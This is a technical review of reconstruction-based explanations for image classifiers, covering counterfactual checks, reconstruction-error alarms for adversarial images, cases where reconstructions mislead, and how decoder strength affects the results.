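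Restoring one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either a closed loop or the corner mark is enough for the classifier to predict a 9, undoing one leaves the other in place, so both seem irrelevant. Copying each changed region from the counterfactual into the real image would show that each is sufficient on its own. The swap is therefore worth running in both directions.

DAC excludes failed translations, so its results apply only to images the generator translated successfully. It also requires one generator for every pair of classes, or 45 for ten digits and 499,500 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

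### Reconstruction error as an alarm

The checks so far compare a reconstruction with the classifier's output. One can also compare it with the input, to find images that don't look like the class the classifier assigned to them. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) does this with capsule networks and with convolutional networks that reserve a group of numbers for each class. The decoder draws the input from the predicted class's numbers, and the alarm goes off if

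$$d(x) = \lVert r(v_{f(x)}) - x\rVert_2 > \theta$$

where $v_{f(x)}$ holds the numbers of the predicted class and $r$ is the decoder. The researchers set $\theta$ so that 5% of ordinary validation images exceed it. If an attack makes the network label a 4 as a 0, the decoder tends to draw something like a 0, which is far from the 4 in the input.

On MNIST, targeted PGD attacks fooled the capsule network 86% of the time, and all the successful attacks set off the alarm. The alarm also responded to ordinary damage. When the colours were inverted, the network misread 91% of the digits, and the alarm caught nearly all of these errors. Blur was harder to detect. The network misread 10.3% of the blurred digits, and the alarm missed about 40% of those errors (4.1% of all blurred digits).

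The alarm is less useful for clean digits. The capsule network misclassified 0.6% of them, and the alarm flagged two thirds of these errors. In a test set of 10,000 digits, about 40 of roughly 500 alarms would correspond to errors. An alarm on a clean digit is therefore a reason to look at the reconstruction more closely, but it does not mean that the label is wrong.

Attackers who know about the alarm can evade it by also keeping the reconstruction error low. On MNIST, such attacks changed the capsule network's label to the target in 50.7% of cases and went undetected in 33.7%. On photographed house numbers, 79.2% succeeded undetected. Some of these altered images also looked like the target class to people, so it was arguably correct not to flag them. The researchers also note that pixel distance measures similarity poorly for complex photographs, and that it makes little sense to reconstruct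 a whole scene, including the background, from the numbers for one object.

The same kind of threshold can be used with a decoder trained on a frozen classifier, but the decoder reconstructs the input from the whole representation instead of one class's numbers. A high error then means the input is unusual, the classifier has discarded much of it, or the decoder works poorly on that input. The reference autoencoder's error on the same image helps distinguish these causes, because it isn't affected by what the classifier discards.

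### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the unchanged reconstruction, because a decoder that fails there can't be trusted with an edited representation.

1. Compare the input's reconstruction error with its usual range. If it is far higher, the image may lie outside what the decoder has learned, and its reconstruction is unreliable.
2. Re-encode the unchanged reconstruction and compare the labels. A different label means that the decoder has lost or replaced evidence on which the decision depends.
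3. Compare the probabilities. If only the label matches, the picture may be a typical member of the class that lacks the original's evidence for other classes.
4. Compare the representations, with the nearest real image as a yardstick. If a real image of something else is closer, the decoder has probably invented much of the picture.
5. After changing the label, run the result through the actual classifier. If it doesn't reach the target class, it is not a counterfactual.
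6. If the method edits the representation, check that the re-encoded representation moved as intended. If it didn't, the label changed for some other reason.
7. Blur the picture and the original, and test the picture on a retrained copy of the classifier. If the new label disappears, the change may be adversarial, though blur alone can't settle this.
8. Repeat the change with a generator trained without the classifier. If it flips the label equally often, the original method's success is not evidence that it has captured what this classifier learned.
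9. Swap the changed regions one at a time, in both directions. If a region has no effect either way, the decoder probably changed it for reasons unrelated to the decision.

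## What a reconstruction cannot establish

A reconstruction can show a feature that the classifier does not use, even when the classifier produces exactly the same label, probabilities and representation for it as for the original input. This happens when the unused feature usually occurs with one that the classifier does use.

### A visible feature that the classifier ignores

Take the garments from the earlier example, with brightness $x_1$ (variance 4) and sleeve length $x_2$ (variance 1), both averaging zero. The classifier scores them by sleeve length alone, so $y = x_2$. This time, however, most long-sleeved garments are also bright, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is then $0.8 \times 2 \times 1 = 1.6$, and the best linear decoder draws

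$$\hat{x}_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_2)}\,x_2 = 1.6\,x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_2 = x_2$$

When brightness has a correlation of 0.8 with sleeve length, the decoder recovers $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of the variance of brightness, compared with none when the two are uncorrelated. The representation contains information about brightness because sleeve length predicts it. The classifier does not use brightness itself, so darkening a garment would not change its score. But the reconstructions show long-sleeved garments as bright and short-sleeved ones as dark, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to brightness.

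The usual safeguards don't catch this mistake. A reference autoencoder limited to one number would store a mixture of the two features and recover 99% of the variance in brightness and 74% of the variance in sleeve length. Brightness would then be visible in both reconstructions, and the reader would conclude that the classifier had kept it. Re-encoding the reconstruction gives exactly the original score, because the sleeve length is correct and the classifier ignores everything else. Agreement from other classifiers adds little evidence, since they tend to agree on any good copy.

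Schneider and Vlachos use their linear model to support a more modest expectation, that a reconstruction should show relevant features in more detail than irrelevant ones. This holds in the example, by 100% to 64%, but it can fail. Suppose a classifier computes its score by adding sleeve length and body length, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and ignores the area of cloth. The area equals the sum of the two lengths plus a variation of variance 0.2, because some garments are wider than others. From the score alone, a linear decoder recovers 50% of the variance of each length and 91% of the variance of the area, so it recovers the ignored feature best.

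Saying that this classifier effectively measures area would predict its scores well for ordinary garments, but not for unusually wide ones. An unusually wide garment has more cloth than a narrow one with the same lengths, but gets the same score.

The best remedy is to decode inputs in which the usual correlation between the features doesn't hold. In the first example, the decoder would give a dark garment with long sleeves ($x_1 = -2$, $x_2 = 1$) a brightness of +1.6, which is plainly wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with a recoloured apple, and the reconstructions had the right colours. But a correct colour shows only that the layer holds the colour. If a layer stored brightness and sleeve length separately, and the weights after it didn't use brightness, the decoder would draw every garment correctly and the decision would still depend on the sleeves alone. Finding out whether the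 classifier uses a feature requires changing that feature and measuring the logits, which can be done without a decoder.

### A decisive feature that hardly shows

A reconstruction can also omit a feature that the classifier relies on, because squared error gives little weight to small features. Suppose a classifier relies on a white mark of four pixels on the black background of a 32 by 32 picture. Leaving out the mark adds $4 \times 1^2 = 4$ to the squared error, while getting the grey level of the whole picture wrong by 0.07 adds $1024 \times 0.07^2 \approx 5$. A decoder that is too small to get everything right, or that has trained only briefly, therefore reduces its error more by getting the grey level right. If the mark occurs in one picture out of a hundred, leaving it out adds only 0.04 per picture on average.

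This preference for large variations can distort comparisons between filters. Using a Gaussian model of four ResNet layers, Spiridonov and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary random filters with random filters that had the same range of strengths as the trained ones. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the filters that let a decoder recover more of the input's variance passed on less information.

A re-encoding check can detect that a reconstruction is missing a mark the classifier relies on, because the classifier's score changes without it. The check can't detect additions that don't affect the score, and it doesn't show what is missing. To find the missing part, one could copy regions of the original into the reconstruction, one at a time, until the original score returns.

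Adding the classification loss to the decoder's training, as Schneider and Vlachos do with their weight $\alpha$, increases the penalty for the omission. However, the decoder can satisfy this loss with any pattern that has the same effect on the classifier, so a correct label doesn't guarantee that it has restored the mark.

### Good pictures from an untrained classifier

A classifier does not have to learn anything for a decoder to reconstruct its inputs well. Schneider and Vlachos stopped a classifier's training at different points, including before it began, and trained a new decoder each time. They don't name the dataset, but the accuracies suggest Fashion-MNIST. They also trained new classifiers on the reconstructions and on the reference copies, as in their fidelity test:

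| Training of the explained classifier | Its own accuracy | Reconstruction error | Accuracy of new classifier, reconstructions | Accuracy of new classifier, reference copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 5.4 | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| 1 epoch | 50.6% | 6.4 | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| 4 epochs | 88.5% | 6.6 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| 16 epochs | 90.2% | 6.2 | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| 64 epochs | 90.4% | 6.1 | 89.5% | 88.9% |

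The untrained network classifies only at chance, yet its reconstructions have the lowest error of any network except the reference autoencoder, and a new classifier still reaches 85% accuracy on them. The autoencoder's error is much lower, at about 3.3 throughout.

Schneider and Vlachos explain the result with random projections. A layer with random weights computes arbitrary combinations of the pixels, and by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, enough such combinations approximately preserve the distances between images. Two different garments therefore still have different representations, and a decoder can learn to tell them apart. Training the classifier to separate the classes loses some of these differences. The reconstruction error doesn't measure progress in learning either. It rises and then falls here, but Schneider and Prabhushankar later observed it falling and then rising.

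*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and others, 2018), which Schneider and Vlachos cite, applies a similar test to saliency maps. It replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. A map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network has learned.

The result of such a test depends on whether one retrains the decoder. A decoder trained on the original network would produce nonsense from a randomised one because it had never seen such representations, so any decoder would pass. Retraining the decoder, as in the table, makes the test harder to pass. The retrained decoder's pictures were generally about as sharp as the reference copies, although some shapes and details differed. A clear picture of a garment is therefore not evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise garments.

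Schneider and Vlachos's fidelity measure responds to training, but only slightly. The difference between the two new classifiers rises from −3.6 percentage points without training to +0.6 after 64 epochs, while the explained classifier gains 80 points. After one epoch, the explained classifier still mislabels half of the pictures, yet a new classifier gets 88% right from its reconstructions. Most of the score evidently comes from what the reconstructions preserve of the garments. Subtracting the untrained result isolates the contribution of training, which is 4.5 of the 89.5 points.

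A decoder may recover the same amount of the input from trained and random filters even if the two networks work quite differently, because the effects of training can largely offset each other. Spiridonov and colleagues gave random filters one property of the trained filters at a time. Copying the patterns that the trained filters pick out raised the recoverable share of the input in 11 of 13 networks. Copying how unevenly the filters respond to different patterns lowered it in all 13, and so did copying how rarely each unit is active. In ResNet-50, the three changes had average effects of +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the total difference between trained and random filters was −0.003.

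The random filters also help to interpret differences between two trained classifiers. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, a decoder recovered 93% of the variance when the network had been trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 49% when it had been trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. This gap does not by itself show that the second network's filters discard more. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the filters of each layer with random ones, the difference between the two networks, averaged over all layers, only fell from 0.060 to 0.057. They infer that the difference comes from the layers' inputs rather than from how the trained filters process them.

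### A sneaker drawn from scattered pixels

In *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules*, Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2018) argue that a reconstruction network can't explain what activates a capsule. The network is trained only to minimize the distance between its output and the input, regardless of what the capsule represents.

Their evidence comes from a new kind of capsule network, which they trained on Fashion-MNIST with adversarial examples and a different routing procedure. They started from random pixels and adjusted them to bring the length of one capsule's vector close to 1, without requiring the picture to look natural. They repeated this 60 times and averaged the five best results.

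The search produced a recognisable garment for most classes, but for sneakers it produced a picture that people could not recognise, even after 15,000 training steps. Peer and colleagues concluded that the network was using the sneaker capsule as a "none of the above" class, which responds to arbitrary inputs. Yet when they gave the network this picture, the decoder reconstructed it as a sneaker.

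During training, the decoder receives the numbers in the sneaker capsule only when the input shows a sneaker, so it learns to draw sneakers from whatever values that capsule holds. Training doesn't teach it how the capsule responds to anything else.

The claim that the network uses sneakers as "none of the above" is weaker. After 5,000 steps, the network had not learned to recognise shirts and labelled none of the 997 correctly. If sneakers had been the class for everything unfamiliar, the network should have labelled some of these shirts as sneakers, but it labelled none that way and mostly chose coats, T-shirts or pullovers. Of the 893 pictures it labelled as sneakers, 760 were sneakers and 116 were sandals. The search also brought the sneaker capsule only to a length of 0.59 after 15,000 steps, compared with 0.8 or more for seven of the ten classes, so it may have missed the features that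 activate this capsule most strongly.

A second network in the same study, which used the routing procedure of Sabour and colleagues and ordinary training, supports the objection better. A few isolated pixels were enough to bring each of its ten output capsules to a length of 0.99. A decoder trained on clothes would probably have reconstructed these pixels as ten clean images of garments.

Much of this also applies to classifiers without capsules. The decoder in ClaDec, the method of Schneider and Vlachos, has no slots for classes, but it also learns to produce only the kind of images in its training data. If scattered pixels give a classifier the same representation as a sneaker, the decoder has to produce the same image for both. Comparing this reconstruction with the scattered pixels will reveal the problem, but re-encoding it won't, because the classifier will correctly recognise it as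 a sneaker. ClaDec does have the advantage that its decoder can't influence the frozen classifier it explains, whereas in the networks of Sabour and colleagues the decoder's error also changes what the capsules contain.

Peer and colleagues instead propose optimising a picture to activate a capsule, but this method also has limits. The picture shows one input that is sufficient to activate the capsule, not what activated it in a particular photograph. The method is useful for finding what else a capsule responds to, while the decoder shows what the capsule's numbers usually mean for ordinary inputs.

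The same question arises for tools that translate a language model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) train one language model to describe a representation in words and another to recover the representation from the description. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they became more informative as it went on. Šekrst and Geld (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026) object that a text can identify a representation while wrongly describing what it does. In the garment example, a description that gave only the decoded brightness, $1.6x_2$, would let a reader recover the classifier's score by dividing by 1.6, although the classifier ignores brightness. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions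 contain false claims about the model's input at a rate that doesn't fall with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) found that unsupported details even increase, while the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Their training method, which models the whole range of representations compatible with a description, curbed that increase. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges every claim in a description separately, since a good score for the whole text doesn't show that each claim is true. Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate methods that inspect internal activity directly, because reading what models write may catch fewer problems as they do more of their reasoning without putting it into words (Lindsey, *Interpretability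 team priorities update*, 2026).

### How strong the decoder should be

A decoder that is too weak may fail to reconstruct information that a layer holds. Spiridonov and colleagues describe how researchers disagree about how to deal with this. Some prefer the simplest possible decoder, so that any success is due to the representation, while others prefer the most powerful one, so that a failure means the representation lacks the information.

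The October 2026 study tries both simple and larger decoders. The simplest is linear, and a formula gives its best weights directly, so the result doesn't depend on how well a training run went. The larger decoders add a network with 1, 4 or 16 times as many hidden units as the layer has outputs. This network contributes nothing at the start of training, so each larger decoder begins at the linear solution.

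A further control used decoders trained on shuffled pairs, in which each representation was matched with the wrong piece of the input. A decoder that scores well on such pairs isn't relying on the representation. The criterion, set in advance, was that the score should stay below 0.1 in at least 90% of the 60 test cases, but it did so in only 58%. The average score was 0.107 for the decoder with a factor of 4 and 0.124 for the one with a factor of 16.

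Spiridonov and colleagues interpret this score as memorisation. That is puzzling, because they measured it on new images, where memorised pairs shouldn't help. A decoder that always outputs the average piece of the input might also get a positive score, depending on how one calculates the variance. Either way, a small recoverable share is not good evidence that a layer holds anything about the particular image.

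The same study had also set a limit on how much a wider decoder could still gain, and many layers exceeded it. Whether a layer did so depended on whether it compressed its input. In all 21 cases where the layer had more outputs than its input had main directions of variation, the wider decoder gained almost nothing. In the other 39 cases, the result was stable only 44% of the time. A missing detail is therefore most ambiguous in layers that compress their input, which are also where one would expect a classifier to discard something.

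Comparisons between trained and random filters were more stable. Replacing the linear decoder with the widest one changed the difference by a median of 0.010 and at most 0.061. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore disregard effects below about 0.01. By this standard, the average difference is too small to interpret in 4 of their 13 networks, including ResNet-50.

They also tested the decoders on a problem small enough to solve exactly. The inputs were black-and-white pieces of photographs, 3 by 3 pixels in size, which have only $2^9 = 512$ possible versions. For each pair of encoders, they checked whether the one that let the decoder recover more of the input also retained more information:

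| Encoders compared | Linear decoder | Linear decoder plus small network | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct, against random | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Trained to predict a label, against random | 67.8% | 76.6% | 90.1% |

The second row is the one that matters for explaining a classifier, and in it the linear decoder ranks the encoders wrongly in almost a third of the pairs. A stronger decoder makes fewer errors, but even the best possible one misranks about a tenth of the pairs, because recovered variance and information are different quantities. Nobody can calculate the best possible decoder for full photographs, so one can only try decoders of several sizes and see whether the conclusion changes. Schneider and Vlachos used a single decoder design, shortened for earlier layers, so their results don't show how much a larger decoder would have recovered.

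### Small images and untested users

Schneider and Vlachos acknowledge that their method works less well on CIFAR-100, which has few and varied pictures per class. They found that people could easily identify only coarse differences there, such as those in shape and colour tone.

Their classifiers performed worst on CIFAR-100 too, and they conclude that explanations are better for classifiers that perform well. This would be a serious drawback, because people often want an explanation when a classifier performs badly. But the shortage and variety of CIFAR-100's pictures may matter more than the classifier's accuracy. In the training experiment, the classifier trained for one epoch was right only half the time, yet its reconstruction error was only about 6% higher than after 64 epochs. One could test this by training two decoders for the same CIFAR-100 classifier, one with many additional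 unlabelled photographs.

The method also can't be used without suitable data. If a company releases a classifier without its training pictures, anyone who wants to explain it this way has to find substitutes, and any imbalance in those pictures will affect the reconstructions.

Much of the evidence for reading decisions from reconstructions comes from work from 2017 to 2022 on images of about 30 by 30 pixels, usually with ten classes. More recent decoders, such as FeatInv, produce convincing pictures from classifiers of full-size photographs, but they rely on image generators that fill in missing detail. Spiridonov and colleagues studied nine networks trained on ImageNet, several with dozens of layers, but did not test whether people can learn anything about a decision from reconstructed photographs.

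There is also little evidence that reconstructions help people predict or correct a classifier. Schneider and Vlachos tested only whether people notice differences. In Giulivi and colleagues' study, reconstructions helped participants predict the classifier's errors but not its correct answers. Neither study had participants correct anything.

Bender and colleagues improved a fireboat classifier by retraining it on decoded edits. This shows that the edits are useful as training data, but it doesn't show that a person could have found the fault by looking at them. Schneider and Vlachos suggest two further studies, one that asks people about specific features and one that uses images whose reference copies also differ from the originals. Both would still test whether people notice differences. To test whether reconstructions help people correct a classifier, researchers could plant a fault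 in one, give one group reconstructions and another group heat maps, let each group choose 100 new training pictures, and compare the accuracy of the retrained classifiers.
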